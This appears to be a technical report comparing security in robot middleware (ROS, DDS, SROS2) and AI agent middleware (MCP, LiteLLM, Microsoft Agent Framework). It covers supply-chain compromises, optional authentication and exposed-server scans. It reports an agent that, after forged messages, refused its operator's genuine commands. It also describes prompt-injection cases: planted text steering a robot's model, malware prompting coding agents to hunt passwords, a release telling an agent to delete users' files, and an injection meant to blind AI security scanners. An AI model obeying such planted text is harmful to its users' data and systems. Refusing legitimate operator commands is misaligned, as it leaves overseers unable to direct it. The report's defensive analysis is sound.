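The researchers also added a second language model that compared each command with the user's request before the robot moved. This reduced the attack's success rate to about 20% but increased the response time from under one second to eight or nine. A robot travelling at one meter per second would cover at least eight meters before it acted on a command to stop. The checking model and two of the four models it checked were from the Llama family. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a less closely related checker might share fewer errors with the models it checks.

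### Where the robot analogy breaks

Most of the ROS and DDS flaws let strangers connect or let malformed data crash a program. Prompt injection differs in ways that affect almost every defense borrowed from robotics.

| | Typical ROS or DDS flaw | Prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the harmful message | An intruder on the network | Often a genuine sender or website |
| How software might recognize it | Missing credentials or invalid data | Only by its meaning |
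| How it reaches the target | Through an open network connection | Through anything the agent reads, even behind a firewall |
| Result of repeating it | Usually the same | May vary from one attempt to the next |
| Repair | Corrected code or safer settings | Training that lowers the success rate, and limits on access |

The variation between attempts makes testing harder. A developer who fixes a DDS crash can resend the message that caused it and see whether it still crashes the program, but an agent that resists a planted text ten times may obey it on the eleventh. A text that works 10% of the time would fail every attempt in about a third of ten-attempt tests.

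In *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined which older defenses still apply. They connected three agents, running on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to lights, switches and other devices in a home. The agents communicated through MQTT, a messaging protocol for connected devices in which programs publish and subscribe to topics, much as they do in ROS.

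All 100 ordinary commands that Zhan and colleagues audited carried complete information about their origin. But the message broker, which passes messages on, also accepted commands with a false sender or no sender, and repeated copies of old commands. The team notes that engineers already know how to handle these problems in robots and industrial control systems. They believe that signed messages, methods for keeping shared records consistent and faster switching between networks would transfer directly to agents, though they did not test these fixes.

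One argument is that the trust model of traditional systems does not transfer to agents. That model relies on each part running a fixed program with fixed abilities. A laser-scanner node publishes distances regardless of the messages it receives, so confirming its identity also establishes roughly what it will do. An agent with a valid identity may still behave differently after reading a web page, so confirming its identity establishes less about its behavior.

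In one unusual case, the model's behavior and the weak middleware both contributed to a failure rather than a hijack. After the team sent a series of forged messages as a test, the main agent began to distrust everything on that channel and refused the operator's genuine commands. The operator had to restore its trust through Telegram, a separate messaging service. A conventional robot program would not have concluded that the channel was untrustworthy, but signed messages might have prevented the failure by letting the agent tell genuine commands from forged ones.

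### What the middleware still controls

A model can act only when other software carries out its proposals, so rules in that software can limit what a misled model does. These rules hold no matter what the model has read, as long as it cannot change or bypass them.

OpenAI introduced a rule of this kind in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts the network requests ChatGPT can use to send data out. The setting is meant to block the last step of a data theft by removing the outside communication in Willison's trifecta. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Willison (2026), it does not prevent prompt injections from appearing in what the model reads, and they could still affect its answers.

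Zhan and colleagues go further and conclude that how people deploy agents affects security more than any measure in the model or its instructions. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they excluded prompt injection. Their main comparison is also uneven. They report that the home system sent no data outside during normal operation, but they counted only the traffic between agents and devices. The home system's models ran mainly in the cloud, and the study left out requests to those models even though it counted such requests for the cloud system.

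Harmful actions that look normal are also hard to catch with a fixed rule. A speed limit would have applied to the Purdue robot instantly, unlike the second model's check, but it would have allowed the wrong turn, because users sometimes want to turn left. A gateway can block payments to new accounts, but it cannot determine whether the clerk wanted to pay an existing supplier today.

The reply also makes the middleware more important to common-mode failure. If thousands of agents rely on the same gateway to contain models that a stranger's text can mislead, a flaw that disables the gateway's rules removes that protection from all of them at once.

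## Whether shared components have brought down or exposed many systems at once

In 2026 attackers twice got malicious code into official releases of the LiteLLM gateway. Incidents like these can test the three views. If sharing is the main danger, a single fault should have reached many systems at once. If popular components are safer because many people watch them, the faults should have been short-lived. If access matters most, the damage should have depended on which credentials were accessible.

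### Microsoft Agent Framework

At 20:35 UTC on November 17, 2026, someone uploaded a malicious version of Microsoft Agent Framework to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. A second malicious version followed 33 minutes later, and both were gone by about 21:30. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), a post from the security company Wiz, reports that both versions collected passwords, keys and access tokens and sent them to the attacker. They mainly targeted Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where they also requested new tokens. The code ran whenever Python started, so it could steal credentials from a machine that never ran an agent.

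Taylor (2026) confirmed the attack on Microsoft's behalf in *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*. The attack affected only the top-level Python package, which mainly installs the framework's other parts. Microsoft told anyone who had installed either version to treat the machine as compromised, replace every credential it could access and rebuild it from a clean image.

The attack could have spread to related packages. According to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026), an account created that same day had permission to publish the package and five related ones. Four of those five install along with the framework, and the last clean version of the framework accepts newer releases of all four. A developer who had pinned the framework to that version could therefore still have received malicious code through one of them. None of the four had a new release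 by November 18, but the account still had publishing access that day.

#### How many systems it reached

Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* puts the package's downloads at about 190,000 a month. If they arrive at an even rate, then

190,000 ÷ (30 × 24 × 60 minutes) ≈ 4.4 downloads a minute

4.4 × 55 minutes ≈ 240 downloads

Read's figure of 41,000 downloads a week gives a similar estimate, about 220 downloads. This assumes that downloads are spread evenly over the week. The estimate might be somewhat low, because the attack happened on a Tuesday afternoon in the United States, when developers may download more than usual.

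The number of compromised machines was probably well below 240. PyPI's download counts include mirrors that copy every new release and security companies' scanners, as well as developers. Many other downloads come from projects that have pinned an older version. The March attack on LiteLLM gives an idea of how much pinning matters. At LiteLLM's average rate of about 1,700 downloads a minute, there would have been some 258,000 while the malicious versions were available. PyPI later counted about 119,000 downloads of those versions, or 46% of that total. If the same share applied to Agent Framework, the estimate would fall to about 110.

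More direct evidence comes from the free public website where the malicious code sent what it stole. The site stores at most 100 requests for each address, and according to Read, it captured no more than 50. At most 50 machines had therefore lost credentials this way when Wiz checked, and possibly fewer, since one machine could send several requests. The post is dated the day of the attack, so it may leave out machines that started an infected copy later, but the site would have stopped storing requests at 100 and closed the address after seven days.

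The download count could also understate the damage. If a company's internal mirror downloads a package once and passes it on to 200 machines, PyPI counts only one download. Deleting the package from PyPI does not remove these copies, or those in caches and disk images. The limit on requests still applies to them, because every copy sent its data to the same address. But nothing limits how often an attacker can use a stolen credential. If one of the 50 requests came from a build server that can install software on 300 other machines, the attacker could reach all 300, even if none of them had ever installed Agent Framework.

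So the attack probably compromised dozens of machines directly, not hundreds or thousands. The number of other systems exposed by the stolen credentials is unknown.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

A LiteLLM gateway often holds the keys to every model provider a company uses, which makes it a valuable target. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM Python package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran on its own code. The attackers had already compromised Trivy, and they used credentials stolen through it to publish under LiteLLM's name.

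Accounts of the size of the attack differ. LiteLLM said that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026) cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in April, gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figures are probably the best, because it runs the registry and had more time to investigate.

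The first report reached PyPI after one hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI blocked the package one hour and 12 minutes later. FutureSearch, a company that uses LiteLLM, was the first to report it. Its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) notes, in an update from that day, that the project owner's account had closed the public warning on GitHub as "not planned" and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch concluded that the attackers had probably taken over the owner's account as well. Users who checked the project's page for advice could therefore have thought the maintainers had dismissed the warning.

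Many people could have received the malicious code without knowing that they used LiteLLM. Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on it, 88% of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. But customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, were safe because the project had pinned the image's package versions.

The 119,000 downloads measure exposure. A figure of 434,000 exposed build pipelines (the automated systems that test and package software) appeared in August. The security company Corgea (2026) cautions against reading too much into the August numbers, since only two versions of one package were confirmed as malicious. Even if the 434,000 figure is right, it counts places where the code might have run, not confirmed thefts.

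The exposure was also fairly small compared with LiteLLM's whole user base. PyPI puts normal traffic at 15 to 20 million installs a week, and installs of the malicious versions came to less than 1% of that. As in the binomial failure rate model, the shared shock hit only some systems, here those that fetched the newest version during those two and a half hours.

### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system, added security checks and began signing its Docker images. On October 21 that system built, signed and published another malicious version.

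This time the official Docker images were affected too. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to malicious images, so choosing the "stable" label would have been no safer than always taking the newest version. Checking the signature would not have helped, because it was genuine. The malicious package was on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and the images were available for almost an hour longer because the LiteLLM team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

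LiteLLM was downloaded 114 million times in the 30 days to early December, according to pepy.tech's download statistics page, *litellm*. That is about 2,640 downloads a minute, or 274,000 in 104 minutes. If 46% of those were of the newest version, as in March, the malicious package was downloaded about 126,000 times, not counting the Docker images. This estimate is rough because LiteLLM may have been somewhat more or less popular in October, so it indicates only that the two attacks were similar in size.

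*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) explains that in May someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an experimental platform where AI agents proposed changes to the company's code. The team noticed quickly and removed the key from view, but never revoked it. The platform held a GitHub token with the full authority of the organization's owner, far more than the agents needed. In October an attacker used the key to get this token, and with it gained control of all the company's code.

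A release normally needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to release fixes faster, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang notes that the owner's token would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

This supports the view that access matters more than flaws in the middleware. The company had given an agent platform far more authority than it needed, so one forgotten key endangered everyone who installed LiteLLM that day.

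### durabletask and Nx Console

Durabletask is Microsoft's Python library for long-running tasks in its cloud. It's general-purpose software rather than agent middleware in the strict sense, but it shows how the same route works at another large supplier. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026), a weekly summary of one criminal group's attacks, reports that attackers published three malicious versions within about 35 minutes on May 19, 2026. SafeDep reports that they used a stolen publishing token.

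The package had about 417,000 downloads a month. At an even rate, that is about 340 in the 35 minutes between the first upload and the last. Hartman says only that the versions came down "within hours", and three hours would mean about 1,700 downloads. The malicious code could also spread between machines in the same cloud account, so the number of affected machines may have been higher than the number of downloads. Some reports said that it could also erase Linux disks, but in late May Hartman was still watching for a first confirmed case of this.

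Attackers compromised durabletask again in June, along with dozens of Microsoft's other open-source projects. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft temporarily removed some of the 73 affected projects and notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded malicious content. Microsoft did not say how many customers it notified.

The day before the durabletask uploads, a related attack compromised Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor. The extension had about 2.2 million installs. The malicious version was available for about 18 minutes, even less time than the durabletask uploads, but a GitHub employee's computer installed it automatically. The attackers used credentials from that computer to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal code repositories. GitHub also named OpenAI, Grafana Labs and Mistral AI as victims. The number of affected machines would have been a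 poor measure of the damage this attack could do, because credentials from one computer gave access to thousands of repositories.

These attacks also led to one another. The Nx Console attackers used credentials from an attack on another set of packages a week earlier, much as the LiteLLM attackers had used credentials from Trivy. PyPI describes this as a cycle that continues as long as each attack yields new credentials. The beta-factor model doesn't account for this because it assigns a fixed probability to a shared failure, whereas here one shared failure made the next more likely.

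### Langflow

Langflow is an agent-building tool that anyone can run on their own server. In March 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw that let a stranger run code on such a server without logging in. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026) reports that attackers first targeted decoy servers run by the security company Sysdig within 20 hours of the disclosure, and first stole data from them just under 25 hours after it.

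Attackers had also exploited an earlier Langflow flaw of this kind. CISA added it to its list of known exploited flaws on May 5, 2025, about five weeks after the repaired version came out. The security company Trend Micro later found attackers using the flaw to add servers to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

By contrast, the 38 decoys that Chen and colleagues ran in late 2023 received no message that could have controlled a ROS 1 robot. Timing may explain part of the difference, because attackers had just learned of the Langflow flaw, while the weakness of ROS 1 had long been known. Langflow servers, unlike most exposed robots, may also hold keys that an attacker can use or sell immediately.

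Sysdig's decoys show that attackers were searching for vulnerable servers, but not how many real ones they broke into. At about the same time, OX Security counted 915 Langflow servers reachable over the public internet, which is a rough upper limit on how many an attacker could have reached that way.

Langflow also complicates the advice to delay updates. Waiting three days before installing new versions would have protected a company from every poisoned release described above, because each was gone within hours. But the same delay in patching Langflow would have left the company's server vulnerable for more than two days after the first attacks.

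### Salesloft Drift

In August 2025 attackers entered hundreds of companies' systems without exploiting a flaw in software those companies ran. Drift, owned by the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat tool that companies put on their websites. It connects to a company's other systems, mainly the customer database Salesforce, to save conversations with potential customers. Each company grants Drift a token for this access, and Drift stored the tokens together.

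Attackers stole the tokens that gave Drift access to its customers' Salesforce accounts. Google's threat intelligence team reported that the attackers used them to copy data from those accounts from August 8 until at least August 18. The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that the customer had approved. On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens, which ended this access for every customer at once.

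Google said more than 700 organizations might have been affected. Many companies, including Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, confirmed that the attackers had taken data from them. The attackers searched the data for passwords and keys that customers had pasted into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, though it saw no suspicious use of them.

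Each Drift token opened only one customer's account, but because a single company held all the tokens, the result was much the same as if one token had opened every account. Using a different language model or agent framework would not have protected a Drift customer. A token with narrower permissions would have limited the loss, and so would keeping passwords out of support messages.

### Failures without an attacker

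The best-known recent case of a shared component bringing down many systems at once was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its software on customers' Windows computers, and withdrew it after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but it disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world. Many of the computers could not restart, so staff had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

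None of the attacks on agent packages approached this scale. The March attack on LiteLLM lasted nearly twice as long and produced about 119,000 downloads, roughly one for every 70 computers that crashed in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. The main reason is probably that CrowdStrike pushed its file to every computer that was online, and customers could not delay that kind of update, while a Python package reaches a machine only when a person or automated process installs it. Agent middleware would be more like CrowdStrike's software if it updated itself, as editor extensions such as Nx Console already do.

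The closest equivalent for AI services was an outage at Cloudflare on November 18, 2025. A database change made a bot-detection file too large, and the software that read the file failed across Cloudflare's network. Many people could not reach services including ChatGPT and Claude, and the worst of the disruption lasted about three hours. Any agent that reached its model or tools through Cloudflare could have stopped too. Nothing was stolen, and most services recovered once Cloudflare had replaced the file.

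Shared middleware can also expose secrets without causing an outage. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug that could write customers' keys into its logs when they used a certain kind of custom safety check. The gateway kept working and no theft is known, but staff who could read the logs might have seen keys they had no right to use.

Precautions can also cause a shared failure. After the November attack, Microsoft closed the public code repository for Agent Framework. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported on December 1 that Microsoft had given no date for reopening it. Agents already running on the framework could continue, but developers everywhere lost access at once to the project's official source code and public bug reports.

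### Comparing the routes

The table compares the incidents. The estimates assume a constant download rate, and the October figure also assumes that 46% of downloads were of the newest version.

| Incident | Route | Duration | Exposed or affected | Known to be compromised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Framework, November 2026 | Poisoned release | 55 minutes | About 240 downloads (estimate) | At most 50 machines when Wiz checked |
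| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Poisoned release | 2 hours 32 minutes | Over 119,000 downloads | Total unknown |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Poisoned release | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | About 126,000 downloads (estimate) | LiteLLM itself; users unknown |
| durabletask, May 2026 | Poisoned release | Hours | At least 340 downloads (estimate) | Total unknown |
| Nx Console, May 2026 | Poisoned release | 18 minutes | 2.2 million installs | GitHub and three other named companies |
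| Langflow, March 2026 | Inherited flaw | Until each owner updates | About 915 public servers | Decoys; real servers unknown |
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Stolen credentials | At least 10 days | Over 700 organizations | Many that confirmed data theft |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Shared service | About 3 hours at its worst | Total unknown | None; a failure |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty update | 78 minutes | 8.5 million computers crashed | None; a failure |

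Stolen credentials have the strongest record of harming many organizations at once. The Drift attack reached more confirmed victims than any of the package attacks and went on far longer, because requests with a valid token look normal. Poisoned releases have also harmed many organizations at once, but most of the large numbers reported for them count downloads or installs, not confirmed victims. Outages of shared services have stopped many systems at the same time, usually for hours.

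Inherited flaws have mostly left systems exposed. Attackers have broken into Langflow servers, but they had to find and attack each one, and there is no good evidence that many were compromised at the same time. The OX Security figures for the MCP kits and most of the ROS record also concern exposure.

The short durations partly support the argument for popular components. Endor Labs detected both malicious versions of Agent Framework within three minutes, and several security companies were watching the same package. An obscure package might have stayed compromised for weeks. But the first version remained available for about half an hour after Endor Labs detected it, and the attacker, who could still publish, then replaced it with a second.

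### Have attackers steered agents?

Nearly all of these attacks were meant to steal credentials or data. The malicious versions of Agent Framework compromised the machines they were installed on, but they did not change how the framework's agents answered questions or called tools.

Attackers have sometimes used agents to start malware, without having to fool the agents' models. Hartman reports that malware in the May campaign changed the settings of Anthropic's Claude Code so that the malware would run again later. The malware in Microsoft's projects in June could start when a developer opened a project in an AI coding tool.

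The Hacker News also describes a package from the same wave of attacks that contained a prompt injection aimed at AI security scanners. The attackers tried to change a model's behavior, but they did so to hide a theft by keeping the scanner from recognizing the surrounding malware.

Two cases from 2025 come closer to steering agents. In August, attackers added malicious code to Nx, the build tool that Nx Console belongs to. The code prompted any coding agents it found on the machine to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, so the goal was again theft. A month earlier, someone had inserted a prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension that instructed the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that the prompt never ran because of a syntax error. Had it worked, a single release could have caused many agents to delete their users' data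 at once.

Attackers have already used poisoned releases to give agents instructions, but no attacker in these incidents secretly redirected the ordinary work of a large number of agents, such as paying invoices. One likely reason is that theft is easier. An attacker can use a stolen cloud key without knowing anything about the agent that held it, but redirecting payments requires some knowledge of how each company's agent works. The October version of LiteLLM also installed a back door through which attackers could run further code. On a gateway, this access could in principle let them alter the messages between agents and their models, but the known thefts did not require it.

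## Authentication: what happens when it is optional

Attackers needed stolen credentials to get into LiteLLM's release system and Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, but they need none when a system accepts anyone who connects. ROS 2 and MCP both support authentication, but ROS 2 leaves it off by default, and MCP lets each server's developer decide whether to use it.

### How SROS2 establishes identity

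SROS2 relies on digital certificates, like those a browser uses to confirm that it has reached a bank's real website. An operator first creates a certificate authority, which signs certificates with its private key. Other programs use the authority's public key to check them. SROS2 stores the authority's files in a folder called a keystore.

The operator then creates an identity for each enclave, a part of the system that shares one set of keys. Fazzari's example is an enclave for a robot's front camera. SROS2 generates a private key for the enclave and a certificate that links the matching public key to the enclave's name, then signs the certificate with the authority's key. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues note in *SROS2* (2022) that one enclave can also cover a whole robot or a swarm. This is less work, but all the robots in the swarm then have the same identity.

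Before two secured programs exchange data, they prove their identities to each other in three messages. Lauser, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distribution and Redistribution*, describe this handshake in detail:

1. The first program sends its certificate, its list of permissions, a random number and a temporary public key.
2. The second program checks the certificate against the authority's public key. It replies with its own certificate, permissions, random number and temporary key, and adds a signature that covers both sides' details.
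3. The first program checks the reply and sends back a signature of its own.

A copied certificate is useless by itself, because only the holder of the private key can produce the signature. The random numbers are new each time, so an intruder cannot reuse signatures from an old handshake. Both programs then calculate the same secret, s, from the temporary keys:

s = SHA-256((gᵇ)ᵃ) = SHA-256((gᵃ)ᵇ)

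Here a and b are the temporary private keys, g is a public number, and gᵃ and gᵇ are the temporary public keys. SHA-256 is a standard scrambling function. The programs use s to set up encryption. An eavesdropper sees gᵃ and gᵇ but cannot feasibly work out s.

Lauser and colleagues used an automated prover to test the handshake against an attacker who can read, change and inject any message. They proved that each side authenticates the other and that the secret stays confidential, provided the underlying cryptography is sound.

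The encryption that follows did less well because the receiver doesn't check whether it has already seen an encrypted message, so an attacker can record one and deliver it again. The attacker cannot read or rewrite the message, but a robot might obey an old speed command twice. Signing the messages' sequence numbers prevents this. The settings file that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues show as SROS2's output turns this signing on, so a robot that uses those settings should be protected.

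### Off by default

Even with security switched on, the default mode is permissive, so a program that cannot find its security files starts without them.

| Setting | Program with its security files | Program without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security off (default) | Runs unprotected | Runs unprotected |
| On, permissive mode (default once on) | Runs protected | Runs unprotected |
| On, strict mode | Runs protected | Does not start |

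If a technician copies new software to a robot but forgets the keystore, the robot won't start in strict mode, and the technician notices at once. In permissive mode, all its programs start unprotected and communicate normally, so the robot seems fine. If only the laser scanner's keystore files are missing, the scanner still starts in permissive mode, but the protected programs won't communicate with it.

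The switches are easy to get wrong. According to Fazzari, security comes on only if the developer types "true" in lower case, and strict mode requires "Enforce" with a capital E. Typing "True" leaves security off, and typing "enforce" selects permissive mode.

Nobody seems to have counted how many ROS 2 systems use SROS2. Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, calls running without it "the common configuration in practice" but gives no figure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a survey of the ROS community in which 73% of participants thought they had not invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% said their organizations had invested. These figures cover security investment in general, so they don't show what share of robots had SROS2 enabled.

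Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues blame the gap partly on tools that are hard to use. The security firm Alias Robotics funded their work, but the procedure they describe supports the claim. A team has to map which programs communicate, define identities and permissions, generate the files, install them on every robot and monitor the network, then start again whenever something changes. SROS2 automates much of this, but in 2022 it had no tool for delivering keys to the robots. A lab with one robot can copy a folder by hand, but a company with 500 robots at customers' sites has to build its own delivery system, and a mistake in that system could expose the private keys.

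Speed is another concern, because encrypting and checking messages takes processing time. White, Caiazza and colleagues (2019) point out in *Network Reconnaissance and Vulnerability Excavation of Secure DDS Systems* that systems built on DDS often have limited bandwidth and energy. A robot that streams camera images while avoiding people has less time to spare than an office program.

### What the handshake revealed

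Developers who did switch security on were not fully protected from eavesdroppers. During the handshake, each program sends its list of permissions before encryption starts, so anyone who can watch the network can read it. According to NVD's entry for this weakness, *CVE-2019-15135*, the list covers everything a program may do, including permissions unrelated to the current connection.

The lists name the topics that each program may read or write. By collecting them, White and colleagues could work out which programs were communicating, without decrypting any messages. ROS 2 topic names often follow standard patterns, so they can also reveal which navigation software or camera driver a robot uses. An attacker could then look for known flaws in that software, or choose which connection to disrupt. If topics are numbered consecutively, an observer could estimate how many alarms or surveillance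 sensors a site has.

The flaw doesn't let an outsider join the network or issue commands. *CVE-2019-15135* (2019), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, still scores it 7.5 out of 10. Like the reflection flaw, it is in the standard, so switching vendors would not have helped.

OMG, the standards body, already knew about the problem. *Avoid sending permissions as part of Authentication Handshake* (2017) records that an engineer at Real-Time Innovations, which makes Connext DDS, reported it in November 2017. In June 2024 OMG deferred the repair again, leaving it out of version 1.2 of the standard.

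Every repair has drawbacks. Programs could wait to send their permissions until they have an encrypted connection, but this might cause delays, and an attacker who took over one trusted program could still collect the others' lists. Programs could also scramble the topic names, but ROS names are so predictable that an attacker could guess many of them. White and colleagues suggest that a program should ideally prove only the permission it needs at that moment, but acknowledge that the computation may be too slow for robots.

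Version 1.2 left the handshake unchanged, according to Lauser and colleagues, but it lets operators protect the discovery messages that precede it with a key that all participants share. The DDS Foundation (2024) presents such keys as a defense against denial-of-service attacks, so they could help against the reflection flaw Maggi and colleagues found. But if an attacker stole one copy of the key, every participant using it would lose this extra protection.

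### How MCP authorization works

MCP uses OAuth, the system behind buttons that let one website access a user's account on another without learning the password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the steps. Suppose the clerk's agent wants to use a remote accounting server that requires a login:

1. The agent's client sends a request without a credential. The server refuses it and replies with the address of a document that names an authorization server.
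2. The client contacts that authorization server and obtains or presents an ID for itself.
3. The clerk's browser opens a login page, where the clerk logs in and approves the access.
4. The browser passes a short-lived code to the client, which exchanges it for an access token. The client also proves that it is the program that started the login, so a stolen code is not enough.
5. The client sends the token with every request, and the accounting server checks that the token is valid and meant for it.

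The last check limits the damage from theft, because a token for the accounting server shouldn't open the payroll server.

MCP's authorization rules apply only to developers who choose to support authorization, which the specification marks as "OPTIONAL", so a remote server that accepts anyone still complies with MCP. A remote server that does support authorization "should" follow the OAuth rules, but in such documents "should" is weaker than "must".

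Local servers should not use this process and instead take credentials from their environment, typically a key the user has saved in the computer's settings. Such keys often stay valid until someone replaces them.

MCP has tightened its rules quickly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the changes. The first version, from November 2024, did not require authentication. OAuth was added in March 2025, and the requirement that a token be meant for a particular server followed in June 2025. The March 2025 specification made authorization optional, so OAuth was mandatory only for remote servers that chose to have authorization, although the paper describes it as mandatory from that month.

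### The July 2026 revision

The final July 2026 text kept authorization optional and mainly strengthened the login process. One change addresses mix-ups, in which a malicious authorization server could trick a client that uses several such servers into handing over a login code from an honest one. Authorization servers should now include their name with the code, and clients must check the name if it is there.

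The client must reject the login if the authorization server has announced that it includes its name but then leaves it out. If the server has never announced this and sends no name, the client skips the check and continues, which leaves a gap in this protection. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision, after server operators have had time to adapt.

The way clients get their IDs is also changing. Many servers have used dynamic registration, in which a program sends its details to the authorization server and immediately receives an ID. This is convenient, but it lets almost any program register. The preferred method is now for the client to use a web address as its ID. The authorization server fetches a description of the client from that address, so the client's identity depends on control of a web domain. Dynamic registration still works, but the Model Context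 Protocol project plans to remove it eventually.

The project also reports that developers spend more integration time on authorization than on anything else, which is similar to the complaint about SROS2. The revision should help a little because clients now specify their application type, which stops authorization servers from wrongly rejecting logins by desktop programs.

### How many MCP servers require a login

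Zhou and colleagues ran the largest of the live scans that measured login methods. They collected 28,715 possible addresses from two search engines for internet-connected devices, then sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection. This confirmed 7,973 live remote servers, and a manual check of 100 of them found one mistake. About 41% of the live servers required no login, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used a fixed token or key.

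The team examined a random selection of the open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one let anyone who connected search a customer database that a company had meant to keep internal. The database held more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Other scans give very different figures, partly because they count different things.

| Study | Sample | Finding |
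| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 servers from two search engines | 41% required no login; 29% used a fixed token or key |
| Padilla | 414 servers from 11 types of source | 91.8% did not use OAuth |
| Wiz | Exposed servers in organizations' cloud systems | About 70% listed their tools to anyone; about 42% returned data |
| Goldberg | 119 of 1,862 exposed servers | All listed their tools to anyone |
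| Sohail | 76 servers from two public registries, June 2025 | 9% listed their tools to anyone |

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports the 91.8% figure, from tests run in July 2026. The figure counts all servers without OAuth, including those with fixed keys, so it is not the share that were open. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. Many of Padilla's servers were short-lived. Of 464 online in one scan, 41.6% were gone three days later.

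Padilla also counts 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. Censys had earlier reported the same number of services that offered control of a system. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, but the figure needs confirmation.

Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* shows why an open list of tools is a poor measure of danger. Some servers let anyone see the list but require a login to run the tools. Others, such as a weather service, are meant for the public and may have nothing to protect. Wiz found sensitive systems behind only about 10% of the exposed servers. In one of the worst cases, a server revealed a named person's retirement-account balance to anyone who called the right tool. Such servers usually store a credential for the database behind them, so the database processes a stranger's request like any other.

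Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* describes an earlier scan by the security company Knostic. The scan's result differs sharply from Sohail's, perhaps because Sohail started from registries that advertise servers to customers, while Knostic searched for any exposed server. Scans that recognize MCP servers by their replies may also miss some that require a login before replying.

The scans also differ on how old the software is. Wiz reports that nearly all the servers in its scan used the first version of MCP, from before the protocol had authentication, while Censys found that version on only 8.3% of servers. The scanners themselves may explain the difference, because a client and server agree on a version when they connect, and a server may answer with an old version if the scanner proposes one.

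#### Flaws in servers that did require a login

Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth, and every one had at least one flaw in its login process. They found 325 flaws, some of which could have let an attacker take over a user's account. Dynamic registration was involved in flaws on 96.6% of the servers.

These 119 servers are not typical of all 2,428 with OAuth. The team considered only the 1,118 that supported dynamic registration, because it could test those automatically. It then removed duplicates and servers it could not test, including 316 behind strict company access controls, which were probably among the better protected. The result shows that mistakes in MCP logins are common, but not that every login is flawed.

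### Why the ROS and MCP counts are not comparable

Scans in 2018 found an average of 123 reachable ROS masters, while Zhou and colleagues found 3,233 MCP servers without a login. These counts are a poor measure of relative danger because the studies searched differently. The Brown team scanned almost the entire public IPv4 internet on one port, whereas the MCP team started from search-engine results. One machine can also host many MCP services, and 387 of the 1,118 servers that the team considered for its login tests were duplicates. Both totals include many systems with nothing valuable behind them, such as robot simulators and MCP demonstrations.

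The shares are not comparable either. ROS 1 masters had no login to switch on, so practically all of them accepted anyone. About 59% of the MCP servers had some form of login, though the protocol did not require it. Many MCP servers connect to users' private accounts, which gives their developers a reason to add a login. A closer comparison would be with the share of ROS 2 robots that use SROS2, but nobody has measured that.

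### Genuine sensors, misleading text

Authentication would only partly protect a robot like the one Dorzhiev tested in simulation. The wheeled ROS 2 robot read text from its surroundings and passed it to a language model, which chose one of two zones to drive to. Dorzhiev added misleading instructions to the text in three different styles and ran each style 100 times on each of five models. On average, the robot went to the wrong zone in 83.5% of runs.

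Two models followed the misleading text every time, while two others never followed one style of it but always followed the other two. The model with 70 billion parameters did worse than one with 8 billion from the same family, so larger models were not reliably safer. Dorzhiev also tested spoken instructions on one model, and they worked in 89 of 90 runs.

In another test, a program posing as the laser scanner sent false distance readings over the robot's network. The language model acted on them in all 90 runs, turning or stopping for obstacles that did not exist. SROS2 was off. Dorzhiev points out that with it on, the other programs should have rejected an intruder without a certificate. This is an inference from how SROS2 works, since Dorzhiev did not repeat the test with it on. It would not apply to an attacker who had taken over a program with permission to publish laser readings.

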